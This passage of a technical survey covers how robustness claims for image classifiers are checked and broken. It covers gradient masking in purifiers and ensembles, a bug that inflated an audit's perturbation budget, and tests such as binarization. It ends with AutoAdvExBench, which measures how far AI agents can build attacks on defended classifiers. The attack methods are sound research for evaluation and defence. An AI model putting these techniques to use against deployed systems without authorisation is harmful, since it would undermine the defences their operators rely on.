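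Attacks designed for purifiers gained little when the gradients were accurate. Wang and colleagues had argued that averaging gradients over all runs steers an attack in the wrong direction, and that attacks should focus on the vulnerable runs. When Kassis and colleagues reimplemented their method, it lowered DiffPure's majority-vote score by three images out of 256. On GDMP, a guided purifier, it did worse than the standard attack.

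Purification also does not reliably help a network that is already robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining purification with adversarial training raised robust accuracy. But when Lee and Kim attacked such a combination with direct gradients, its accuracy was 58.24%, compared with 69.03% for the adversarially trained network alone.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which noise does not easily hide. It cut DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to 3.13% on the WideResNet-70-16, and an adversarially trained network behind DiffPure fell to 0.78%. The attack limits a measure of visual similarity instead of the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change, so these results are not comparable with scores at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for another version of DiffPure under this attack and a substantially better result for its own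 new purifier.

### Gaussian noise and a bilateral filter

A much simpler purifier came close to the top of the CIFAR-10 rankings in June 2026. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) described it in *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters*, a poster at the computer-vision conference CVPR. The purifier adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 46 brightness levels, then applies a bilateral filter up to 100 times. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those with similar colours, which smooths the image but preserves edges. Unlike DiffPure, this purifier is used with an adversarially trained network, whose training includes the noise and the filter.

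The best model, a WideResNet-82-12, scored 74.32% under AutoAttack. This would rank second by AutoAttack score, between MeanSparse's uncorrected 75.28% and the top-ranked model's 73.71%. Under the version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness, it scored 73.00%, which would rank third by best known robust accuracy. The model is not on the leaderboard because RobustBench excludes random models.

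The averaged attack is more relevant and made a larger difference on smaller networks. The accuracy of a WideResNet-28-4 with the preprocessor fell from 67.24% to 62.36%, still above the 58.28% of the same network without the preprocessor. Stalder and colleagues also ran PGD with EOT, but averaged only two gradient samples per step, a tenth as many as Lee and Kim used.

They did design an adaptive attack, TABPDA, which leaves out the noise and attacks the filtered image. Their reasoning is that the noise has a mean of zero, so the filtered clean image is the preprocessor's average output. That would be correct for a linear filter, but the bilateral filter is not linear. In a patch of plain sky, neighbouring pixels have almost the same colour, so the filter weights them heavily. Adding noise usually makes their colours differ so much that the filter gives them very little weight. TABPDA therefore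 computes its gradients on images quite unlike those the network receives.

Stalder and colleagues ran TABPDA for ten steps on two smaller networks, and the preprocessor still improved robust accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the standard budget. At larger budgets, the preprocessor helped much less under TABPDA than under the other attacks, and they suspect that the filter masks some gradients.

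No outside team seems to have published an adaptive attack on this defence. Such an attack would be far easier to run than one on DiffPure, because the filter is differentiable and 100 passes of it take less than 0.1% of the computation of one pass through the network. An attacker could therefore backpropagate through the real noise and filters with 20 or more samples per step. The same architecture without the preprocessor, trained by another group on three times as many synthetic images, has 71.41% robust accuracy. The defence would lose its lead over that model if a better attack lowered its score by only 1.6 points.

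## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: a failed defence and an audit with a bug

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced another randomised defence in August 2024 and reported scores above the best on RobustBench. That November, outside researchers reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) that their attack cut the defence's accuracy almost to zero. But a bug in their code had let the attack change images by up to 20 times the permitted amount. With the bug fixed, the attack still removed most of the defence's apparent robustness.

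### Four resolutions, many layers and a vote

The defence turns an ordinary image network into an ensemble of its own layers.

1. It copies the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges the copies to the same size and stacks them, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The inspiration was the tiny involuntary movements of the human eye.
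2. It takes a prediction from the network's intermediate layers as well as from its last one, using a small linear classifier trained on each layer.
3. It combines these predictions with a voting rule called CrossMax.

The second step rests on an experiment with a ResNet-152. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the last layer, most earlier layers still recognized the original object. Attacks on early layers also failed to fool the middle and late ones. But each attack targeted a single layer, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to fool many layers at once.

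CrossMax is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the result. It first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the predictors. Finally, it takes the $k$-th highest value for each class, with $k$ a small number such as 2 or 3. (For ensembles of equally good models, it takes the median instead.) Here is a made-up case with three predictors, one of which an attacker has fooled completely:

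| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 4 | 1 | −6 |
| Predictor 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Predictor 3, fooled | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| **Ordinary average** | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| Predictor 1 after both subtractions | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Predictor 2 after both subtractions | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Predictor 3 after both subtractions | −20 | 0 | −14 |
| **CrossMax, second-highest value** | 0 | −2 | −6 |

The average gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "cat". CrossMax is also awkward for a gradient attack. The dog score depends only on predictor 2, but as the attack proceeds, the score can switch to a different predictor, which abruptly changes the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended these switches to make the attacker's task harder.

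The cat score has zero gradient because two predictors rank "cat" first, which keeps the score at exactly 0 under any small change. In a network with dozens of layers, a few layers could rank "dog" first while a few others still ranked "cat" first. Both classes would then score 0, and the attacker could not use the gradients of those two scores to break the tie.

### The claimed scores

The best models combined three of these self-ensembles, again with CrossMax. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested them at 8/255 with AutoAttack's software setting for random models, which runs Auto-PGD with two losses and averages over the randomness. They also trained some models on FGSM examples, which they call light adversarial training. Accuracies are in per cent:

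| Dataset | Light adversarial training | Test images | Headline accuracy | Left after both attacks | RobustBench leader at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 128 | 71.88 | 68.75 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 128 | 78.13 | 72.65 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 512 | 48.16 | 37.32 | 42.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 512 | 51.28 | 43.04 | 42.67 |

The headline figure appears to come from feeding the finished adversarial images back to the model. Because the model is random, it can correctly classify an image that fooled it earlier. The next column counts an image as lost if either attack succeeded, and by that count only one of the four models beats the leader, by less than half a point. The headline figure is a reasonable estimate for an attacker with a single try, but the claimed lead depended on choosing it. With only 128 CIFAR-10 images, a score of 78% also has a standard error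 of about 3.7 points, and the claimed lead was 4.4 points.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested for gradient masking by replacing the $k$-th highest value in CrossMax with an ordinary mean. If the vote had been masking gradients, this change should have made the model much easier to attack. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06% on a CIFAR-100 model, and they argued that masking would have caused a far larger drop. But both versions kept the random noise and shifts, so the test could not rule out masking caused by those.

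Ensemble Everything Everywhere also made a visual argument. Attacks on most networks look like noise, but attacks on this one produced recognizable objects. One turned a pear into two apples by adding a dividing edge. The paper proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. However, the pear and similar examples allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the budget used for the scores. A model can have sensible large-scale gradients and still be easy to fool within 8/255.

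### Diagnosing the masking

Zhang and colleagues concluded that both the randomness and the ensembling severely masked gradients. They plotted the loss surface, the kind of check that had helped explain k-WTA. They also ran a unit test that plants adversarial examples for an attack to find, and the pass rate was only 60%.

Their attack combined standard techniques, including EOT to handle the noise, shifts and colour changes. Another was transfer from a model that is easier to attack, which can avoid the vote's awkward gradients. The attack also ran PGD in repeated rounds, up to 20 by default, to refine the perturbation. The bug was in the code that connected these rounds.

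### A budget that grew with every round

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort found the bug. He wrote his own version of the attack, tracked the size of the perturbations, and could not reproduce the published result. He then read the attackers' code, which was in a private repository.

The PGD function itself was correct. After every step, it compared the altered image with the image it had received and limited the difference to 8/255. But each new round received the previous round's output instead of the original image, so it could change the image by up to another 8/255.

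The first round can raise a colour value of 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, to 108. The second starts from 108 and can raise it to 116, and so on up to the maximum of 255. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8 levels after one round, 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and about 30.5 after four. Twenty rounds allow a change of up to 160 levels.

After 16 rounds, the allowance is 128 levels, enough to turn any image into a uniform grey, so we would learn nothing about this classifier from a score near zero. Not every image changed that much, but one that Fort shows changed by 83 levels and is obviously noisy.

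Jie Zhang confirmed the bug to Fort by email on 10 December 2024, less than three weeks after the paper appeared. Two days later, Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake". The corrected version came out in February 2025 under a more neutral title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*:

| Accuracy at a stated budget of 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
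|---|---|---|
| Before the new attack | 48% | 62% |
| First version, with the bug | 1% | 4% |
| Corrected version | 14% | 11% |

The original conclusion mostly holds. The corrected attack still lowers accuracy by 34 points on CIFAR-100 and 51 on CIFAR-10, which leaves the CIFAR-10 model far below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The new version also includes a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who attacked the defence with Auto-PGD. This is a useful check because a second team using its own attack is unlikely to repeat the same coding error.

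Carlini, who co-wrote this audit, had earlier had to correct the 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning. As in this audit, the corrected attack still broke the defence.

### Measuring the perturbation

Evaluators routinely check that the model mislabels an altered image. Checking that the image also lies within the budget takes one subtraction per image:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

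where $x'$ is the final altered image and $x$ is the original, loaded again from the dataset. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and run this check in a separate script.

Using a separate script matters because a check inside the PGD function would have passed in every round. The function was already treating the wrong image as the original. Saving the images also lets other people measure them without rerunning the attack or reading its code. The check should allow for tiny rounding errors, but rounding can't explain a change of 83 levels instead of 8.

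The tests that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019 would not have caught this bug, because they are designed to detect attacks that are too weak. An attack that exceeds its budget easily beats black-box attacks and drives accuracy to zero, so it passes those tests. It can also make a sound defence look worthless, the opposite of the error a weak attack causes.

### What was left of the defence

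Fort accepts that the defence has some weakness but argues that its robustness is "non-trivial". His own attack, kept within 8/255, left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the corrected 14%, because Zhang and colleagues had attacked a simpler demonstration version from a public notebook, whereas Fort used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. But Fort describes his figure as preliminary, and he was attacking his own defence. Even if the figure is right, it is less than half the 48% originally claimed.

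He also questions whether all the successful attacks should count as failures. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes. Most people saw a road where the original showed a house, and a mountain where it showed the sea, matching the model's predictions. If a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see, some of the model's "errors" are reasonable. But two chosen images and a restricted list of answers can't show how often this happens, and it would have to happen very often to explain a fall from 48% to 14%.

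In the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, written at TU Wien and ETH Zurich, Jabary (2025) tested the defence independently. Jabary first rebuilt it from the paper, then switched to the designers' code when they released it. The code contained improvements that the paper had not mentioned, including shuffling the order of the resolutions during training. Jabary compared eight training recipes, with and without shuffling, the random noise and light adversarial training. Shuffling alone reduced robustness, and using all three together gave the best results. Jabary found the architecture promising but concluded that "zero-cost robustness" was still unachievable without adversarial training. The main evaluation covered only CIFAR-10 because computing time was limited.

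### A front end with a skip connection

Boytsov and colleagues put a small denoising network in front of a frozen classifier. The network has no random noise or voting rule, which are obvious places to look for gradient masking. Its skip connection adds the input image back to the output of its convolutional layers, and skip connections normally help gradients flow through a network.

This front end nevertheless masked gradients almost completely. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with no adversarial training had 0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Adding the front end raised accuracy under the same attack to 88%, compared with 91% on clean images. The model also failed the unlimited-budget test, because its accuracy stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every colour value by the full range.

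The skip connection also makes the defence easy to bypass. The front end returns nearly the same image it receives, so BPDA with the identity function reduced accuracy to 0%.

Square Attack exposed the masking too, as long as the model was deterministic. Boytsov and colleagues then built a random version that picks one of three such models each time it runs. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent at 8/255, on 500 images:

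| Model with front end | Clean | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack | Front end bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, ordinary training | 91 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three | 91 | – | 70 | 3 |
| One model, adversarially trained at 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Random choice of three | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

The last model would have led RobustBench by about 17 points if the leaderboard accepted randomized models and relied on AutoAttack alone. Its real robust accuracy is at most about 18%. In the last two rows, the attacker bypassed the front end by making adversarial images against the classifier alone and transferring them to the full model.

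When the model changes between queries, Square Attack has no reliable way to measure whether a change to the image has helped. Even without front ends, a random choice among three ordinary ResNet-18s kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 1% for a single network. Gradient attacks still worked on those networks. The front end disabled AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and the random choice disabled most of its black-box search.

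The software's setting for random models makes this worse because it leaves out Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues added the attack back for their tests, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the unmodified setting for their headline scores. They had run all four attacks during development, though without the averaging meant for random models.

Both training recipes also used a low learning rate. Boytsov and colleagues trained the front end only briefly, at a rate of around one millionth. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that their network became robust only when they fine-tuned it at a low learning rate, and that its measured robustness peaked early and then declined. Neither result proves that slow, brief training causes masking, but robustness that appears after so little training should be tested with an attack that bypasses the new component.

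## The binarization test: checking the attack before trusting the score

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search is weak. The 2019 checklist and AutoAttack's warning rely on symptoms of a weak search, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a more direct check, the binarization test. They alter the defended model so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget, then run the evaluator's own attack on the altered model. If the attack misses these examples, it could easily have missed examples in the original model too.

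"Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations" compares a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without showing that the theorem is false. In the same way, a failed binarization test discredits an evaluation even if nobody has broken the defence.

### How the test plants an adversarial example

The test keeps the defended model's feature extractor, meaning every layer except the last, and replaces the final linear layer with a two-class one. For each image:

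1. Draw 999 random points around the image, leaving a gap of 5% of the budget between them and the edge of the permitted box. These points and the image itself form class 0.
2. Draw one point from a corner of the box, where every colour value has changed by the full 8/255. This is the planted example, and it forms class 1.
3. Run all the points through the feature extractor and train a linear layer to separate the two classes. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
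4. Move the decision boundary very close to the planted example, which makes it harder to find. Rescale the outputs to the range of the original model's scores, because some attacks fail on very large or very small scores.
5. Run the original attack with its original settings, and record whether it finds any point of class 1 within the budget.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also check how hard the test is by running a random search, which tries a few hundred points in the box.

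Suppose an image has only two values, (0.5, 0.5), the attack budget is 0.1, and the features are the values themselves. Both values of every class 0 point lie between 0.405 and 0.595, and the planted example is the corner (0.6, 0.6). The score $x_1 + x_2 - 1.195$ separates them, since it is at most −0.005 for class 0 and 0.005 for the corner. PGD with steps of 0.01 starts at a score of −0.195 and gains 0.02 per step, so it succeeds at the tenth step. A seven-step attack stops at −0.055 and fails, even though its gradients are exact.

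Over 100 images, the results might look like this:

| Attack succeeds on | Random search succeeds on | Test score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 5 | 0.62 | The attack is too weak |
| 98 | 5 | 0.98 | The attack passes |
| 98 | 90 | 0.98 | The test is too easy to tell |

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. This lets the evaluator make the test easy enough for nearly any attack to pass, so a test score means little without the random search's success rate.

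### Eleven of thirteen evaluations failed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, including thermometer encoding, k-WTA and Feature Scatter, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven evaluations failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

The first defence, by Sarkar and co-authors, had a test score of 0.04. The fault was in its batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread. These statistics should stay fixed after training, but the evaluation code kept updating them, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

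The second, by Yang and co-authors, uses a detector to reject adversarial images, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. This defense needs two versions of the test. The regular version plants an example that the detector accepts. But the detector may reject very little in this artificial setting, so an attack that doesn't account for it could still pass. The inverted version therefore plants an example that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an image that triggers the detector. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions because it didn't account for the detector. A new attack, which also made the image's features resemble those of an ordinary image, scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

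All thirteen original evaluations were known to be faulty, so the eleven failures measure how well the test detects faults, not how common faults are. The stronger attacks that broke the defences provide a partial check for false alarms. Four of them also failed the test despite lowering robust accuracy by at least 12 points, so an attack can fail the test and still be strong enough to disprove a robustness claim.

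### What a pass leaves open

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, for a defence by Sen and co-authors, the attack worked but the evaluators had called it incorrectly, so it pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. When the model had misclassified a clean image, the attack could correct the mistake. The test can't detect this error because its two-class model classifies every clean image correctly.

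The other was for Feature Scatter, whose claimed robustness AutoAttack had already shown to be far too high. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images in its test, even with 9,999 class 0 points instead of 999, so passing the test was almost no evidence that the attack was strong enough.

Passing even a hard test shows only that the attack can find one kind of adversarial example in a modified model. Those in the original model may be harder to find. The test also needs changes for classifiers without a linear final layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues doubt that it can be adapted to some generative classifiers.

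### Six indicators of a failed search

A low test score tells the evaluator that the attack is weak, but not what to repair. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead look for specific faults in the attack's own run:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA, or a loss that avoids the numerical problem |
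| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more among points very close to the image | EOT, averaging over random choices or noisy copies |
| Silent success | The search passes through an adversarial example but returns a different image that fails | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
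| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the change | A different loss |

Two of these need a formula. For unstable predictions, let $L_0$ be the loss at the image and $L_1,\dots,L_{100}$ the losses at 100 random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001. For incomplete optimization, let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the best loss found by step $i$ of $n$. The indicators trigger when

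$$\min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\,1\Big) \ge 0.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}} \ge 0.01 .$$

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on about ten images before running the full attack, to avoid running a faulty attack for hours. The evaluator checks the next three with data from the full run, and uses the last for attacks that still fail for no obvious reason.

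Pintor and colleagues repaired the evaluations of seven defences this way, testing each on 100 images. Accuracy had been between 32% and 95% in the original evaluations and was at most 9% after the repairs. A detector called deep neural rejection, which nobody had broken before, fell from 75% to 3%. An undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered no indicators.

The silent-success indicator exposed a fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks). The code returned the last point of the search, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original-style attack on k-WTA, this fault discarded a successful adversarial example for 23% of the images.

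The unconstrained-attack indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues found that all five RobustBench models they tested triggered it, on two to five of the ten images each, and called those evaluations unreliable. But later attacks have usually lowered the scores of adversarially trained models by only a few tenths of a point. An attack can fail at an enormous budget and still work well at 8/255, as it did on one of the ballot classifiers. The indicator is therefore a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

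If no indicator triggers, the attack may still have a fault that isn't on the list. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find bugs but can't prove that there are none. The binarization test is broader because it doesn't require knowing why an attack fails, and it also works for black-box attacks.

### When TRADES masks its gradients

Even a standard training method can mask gradients in some runs and not in others. TRADES, which Zhang and co-authors published in 2019, is a common form of adversarial training. It minimizes

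$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where the first term rewards correct answers on clean images and the second penalizes any difference between the outputs for clean and attacked images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures that difference, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs had these accuracies, in per cent at 8/255:

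| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Masked | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The second network scores better on clean accuracy and PGD, but AutoAttack shows it is only about half as robust as the first. Researchers often use a short PGD attack to choose which version of a network to keep, so they could easily pick the masked network.

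Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if Square Attack left accuracy at least 8 points lower than PGD did. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the number of masked runs out of ten was:

| $\beta$ | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run out of 18 had masked gradients. The usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training also helped. With it, none of three CIFAR-100 runs with $\beta=3$ had masked gradients, although all three with $\beta=1$ did. These results are a reason to check each TRADES model, especially one trained with a small $\beta$, but not to distrust every published TRADES score.

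To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues use the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC), a measure from earlier work. If PGD stops at $x^k$, where the loss has gradient $g$, then for an $\ell_\infty$ budget

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k-x,\ g\rangle .$$

FOSC is how much further the loss could rise within the box if its slope stayed the same. On the toy classifier from the first section, with the fall in the "cat" score as the loss, FOSC is about 0.031 after three steps of 2/255. The fourth step raises the loss by exactly that amount, and FOSC drops to zero. On a jagged loss surface, FOSC can stay high because the gradient keeps pointing to a different part of the box.

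A second measure, the average cosine similarity between the signs of the gradients at different steps, falls when those gradients point in unrelated directions. In a masked run, both measures changed sharply in the same epoch (one pass through the training images), while accuracy under PGD hardly moved. However, FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would miss masking caused by saturated outputs.

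Li and colleagues trace the masking to the second term of the TRADES loss. Training can reduce this term either by making the network's outputs more stable or by degrading its gradients until the training attack no longer finds large differences. When they replaced that attack with ordinary PGD, the masking almost disappeared, but clean accuracy fell by about three points.

Some masked runs recovered without intervention, after an unusually large training step. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold. They also never kept a network from an epoch above the threshold. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, the same as in regular runs.

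### AttackBench: ranking the attacks

Evaluators also have to choose an attack and an implementation of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations, with over 800 configurations, on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, some robust and some not. A wrapper around each model counts forward and backward passes, stops the attack after a fixed number, and keeps the best adversarial example found. This prevents an attack from ranking higher simply by running longer.

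AttackBench looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. For each attack, it plots the model's accuracy against the budget and measures the area $A$ under the curve, so a better attack has a smaller area. The benchmark then combines all the attacks, taking the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image, which gives a best-known area $A^*$. With clean accuracy $\rho$ and $\varepsilon_0$ as the budget at which the combined attacks bring accuracy to zero, an attack's local optimality is

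$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 2 and 6 brightness levels. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 6 and $A^*$ is 4. An attack that needs 3 levels for the first image and fails on the second has an area of 4.5, so its local optimality is $(6-4.5)/(6-4) = 0.75$. An attack that matches the best known change on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. The ranking uses the average local optimality over all models, called global optimality.

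Only a few attacks were consistently near the top. In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues name Auto-PGD, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD. The differences between implementations of the same attack were more striking. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Small differences in code, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss, often caused these gaps. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which stopped attacks from finishing.

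A paper that reports "robust accuracy under Auto-PGD" may be using a much weaker attack than its readers assume. The ranking scores each attack against the best image changes found by any tested attack, so a new attack can lower every existing score. The metric also covers a range of perturbation budgets, while RobustBench uses only one. Even an attack that ranks highly on the nine tested models could fail on a new defence, and the binarization test checks for that failure.

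### Proposals from 2026

Two newer proposals have had much less testing. AUTO-ART, Talluri's software for automated robustness tests, screens models for gradient masking before it runs attacks that need a lot of compute. It detected masking in 11 of 12 setups known to have it, or 92%. But Talluri chose the threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 setups, so the result is weak evidence of how well the screen would work on new models. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 64% to 100%, because there were so few setups.

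AUTO-ART calls its main signal FOSC, but the formula computes the average length of the gradient, not the measure Li and colleagues use. Long gradients count as a warning, so the signal would miss masking that makes gradients vanish. The screening also compares white-box and black-box attacks and checks how sensitive the gradient is to noise. It flagged two of ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, neither of which has AutoAttack's warning. Talluri offers their lower robust accuracy as supporting evidence, but a model can have low robustness without masking its gradients. He lists testing on other datasets as future work.

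Durgule recorded every step of PGD on three small Fashion-MNIST networks, one undefended and two adversarially trained, to see which measurements reflect robustness. The two trained networks had similar loss curves, although their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness and that the number of steps before the first error is a better one. But he recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have nearly the same robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so one would expect similar curves. Counting steps also comes close to measuring robust accuracy itself, since the images still classified correctly after every step are the ones that count as robust.

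His results on gradient direction are more useful. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, which was at least as robust. Low similarity therefore isn't enough to diagnose masking. The study included no network known to mask its gradients and did not use AutoAttack, so it can't show whether any of these measurements would detect a false score.

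## AutoAdvExBench: AI agents that attack defences

The binarization test and the failure indicators help an evaluator check and repair an attack, but someone still has to design it. Designing an attack on an unusual defence takes an expert, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no tool could automate the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark released in March, measures how much of this work AI agents can do. An agent here is a large language model that can read and write files, run code and choose its next action based on the results. The agent has to break 75 defended image classifiers, a task that researchers themselves publish papers on.

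### From 612,495 papers to 51 implementations

Carlini and colleagues wanted defences as researchers had actually released them, so they started from nearly every paper posted to the arXiv preprint server in ten years:

| Filter | Papers left |
|---|---|
| None | 612,495 |
| A simple text classifier looks for adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| GPT-4o, a language model, looks for possible defences | 1,652 |
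| People select clear, varied defences with public code | 211 |
| People get the code to run | 46 |

Most of the 211 failed at the last step, even after a few hours of work on each. The usual causes were outdated software libraries and missing instructions.

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one independent version. Carlini and colleagues kept only a few variants of adversarial training, because the variants differ in how they train the network but look alike to an attacker. The set also includes thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning, k-WTA, the neural ODE and Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

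The other 24 defences come from a Google self-study course that Carlini and Kurakin released in 2020. They are real defences rewritten to be as short and clear as possible, so comparing the two groups should show how much messy code slows an agent down.

Some of the 51 defences are less informative than others. Seven appear to be numbered versions of a single codebase, and none of the tested agents got a result on any of them. Another, DISCO, has 8.9% accuracy before any attack, so the benchmark's copy is probably faulty.

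### What the agent returns and how the benchmark scores it

The agent can receive the paper describing the defence, the source code, a working function that runs the defence, the perturbation budget and 1,000 test images. It must return 1,000 altered images within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 for MNIST. The ImageNet budget is twice RobustBench's. The agent can use any method and any amount of computation. Giving it the paper did not help, and sometimes made it do worse.

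The agent returns images, so an evaluator can measure the perturbations and the defence's accuracy without trusting the agent's code. Measuring the perturbations would have caught the bug in the human audit of Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

The main result is a curve of each defence's robust accuracy under the agent's attack, sorted from lowest to highest. A better agent produces a lower curve. For a single number, Carlini and colleagues suggest either the average robust accuracy or the number of defences left with less than half their clean accuracy. If four defences each have 90% clean accuracy and the agent leaves them with 2%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the average is 45.5% and the count is two. They give 85.8% as the average for an attack that returns the images unchanged, although the clean accuracies they list for the individual defences average about 83%.

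The success rates below use the half-accuracy rule, under which even a perfect attacker could not reach 100%. On RobustBench, the model by Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% best known robust accuracy. This is still above half its clean accuracy (43.57%), so the strongest evaluation on record would not count as a break. Stronger adversarially trained networks are even further above the threshold. The rule also excludes the kind of correction that matters most near the top of a leaderboard, such as the neural ODE's drop from 71.28% to 64.20%.

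### Four stages, and where the agents got stuck

Simply asking a language model for an attack did not work. Three models, given the paper and the code, broke none of the defences, even with eight attempts each. When they could see the output of their code and rewrite it up to 30 times, the best of them broke three. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through the steps a human attacker would take:

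1. Write a function that takes an image as an array of numbers and returns the defence's class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable, which may require replacing some components, as BPDA does.
3. Run the single-step FGSM attack to check that the gradient leads somewhere useful.
4. Extend it to an iterative attack such as PGD. The benchmark scores the images from this stage.

The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations each model got through each stage. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini are OpenAI's models, and the two Sonnets are Anthropic's. Judging the middle stages is partly subjective, but the last row of counts uses the half-accuracy rule.

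| | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
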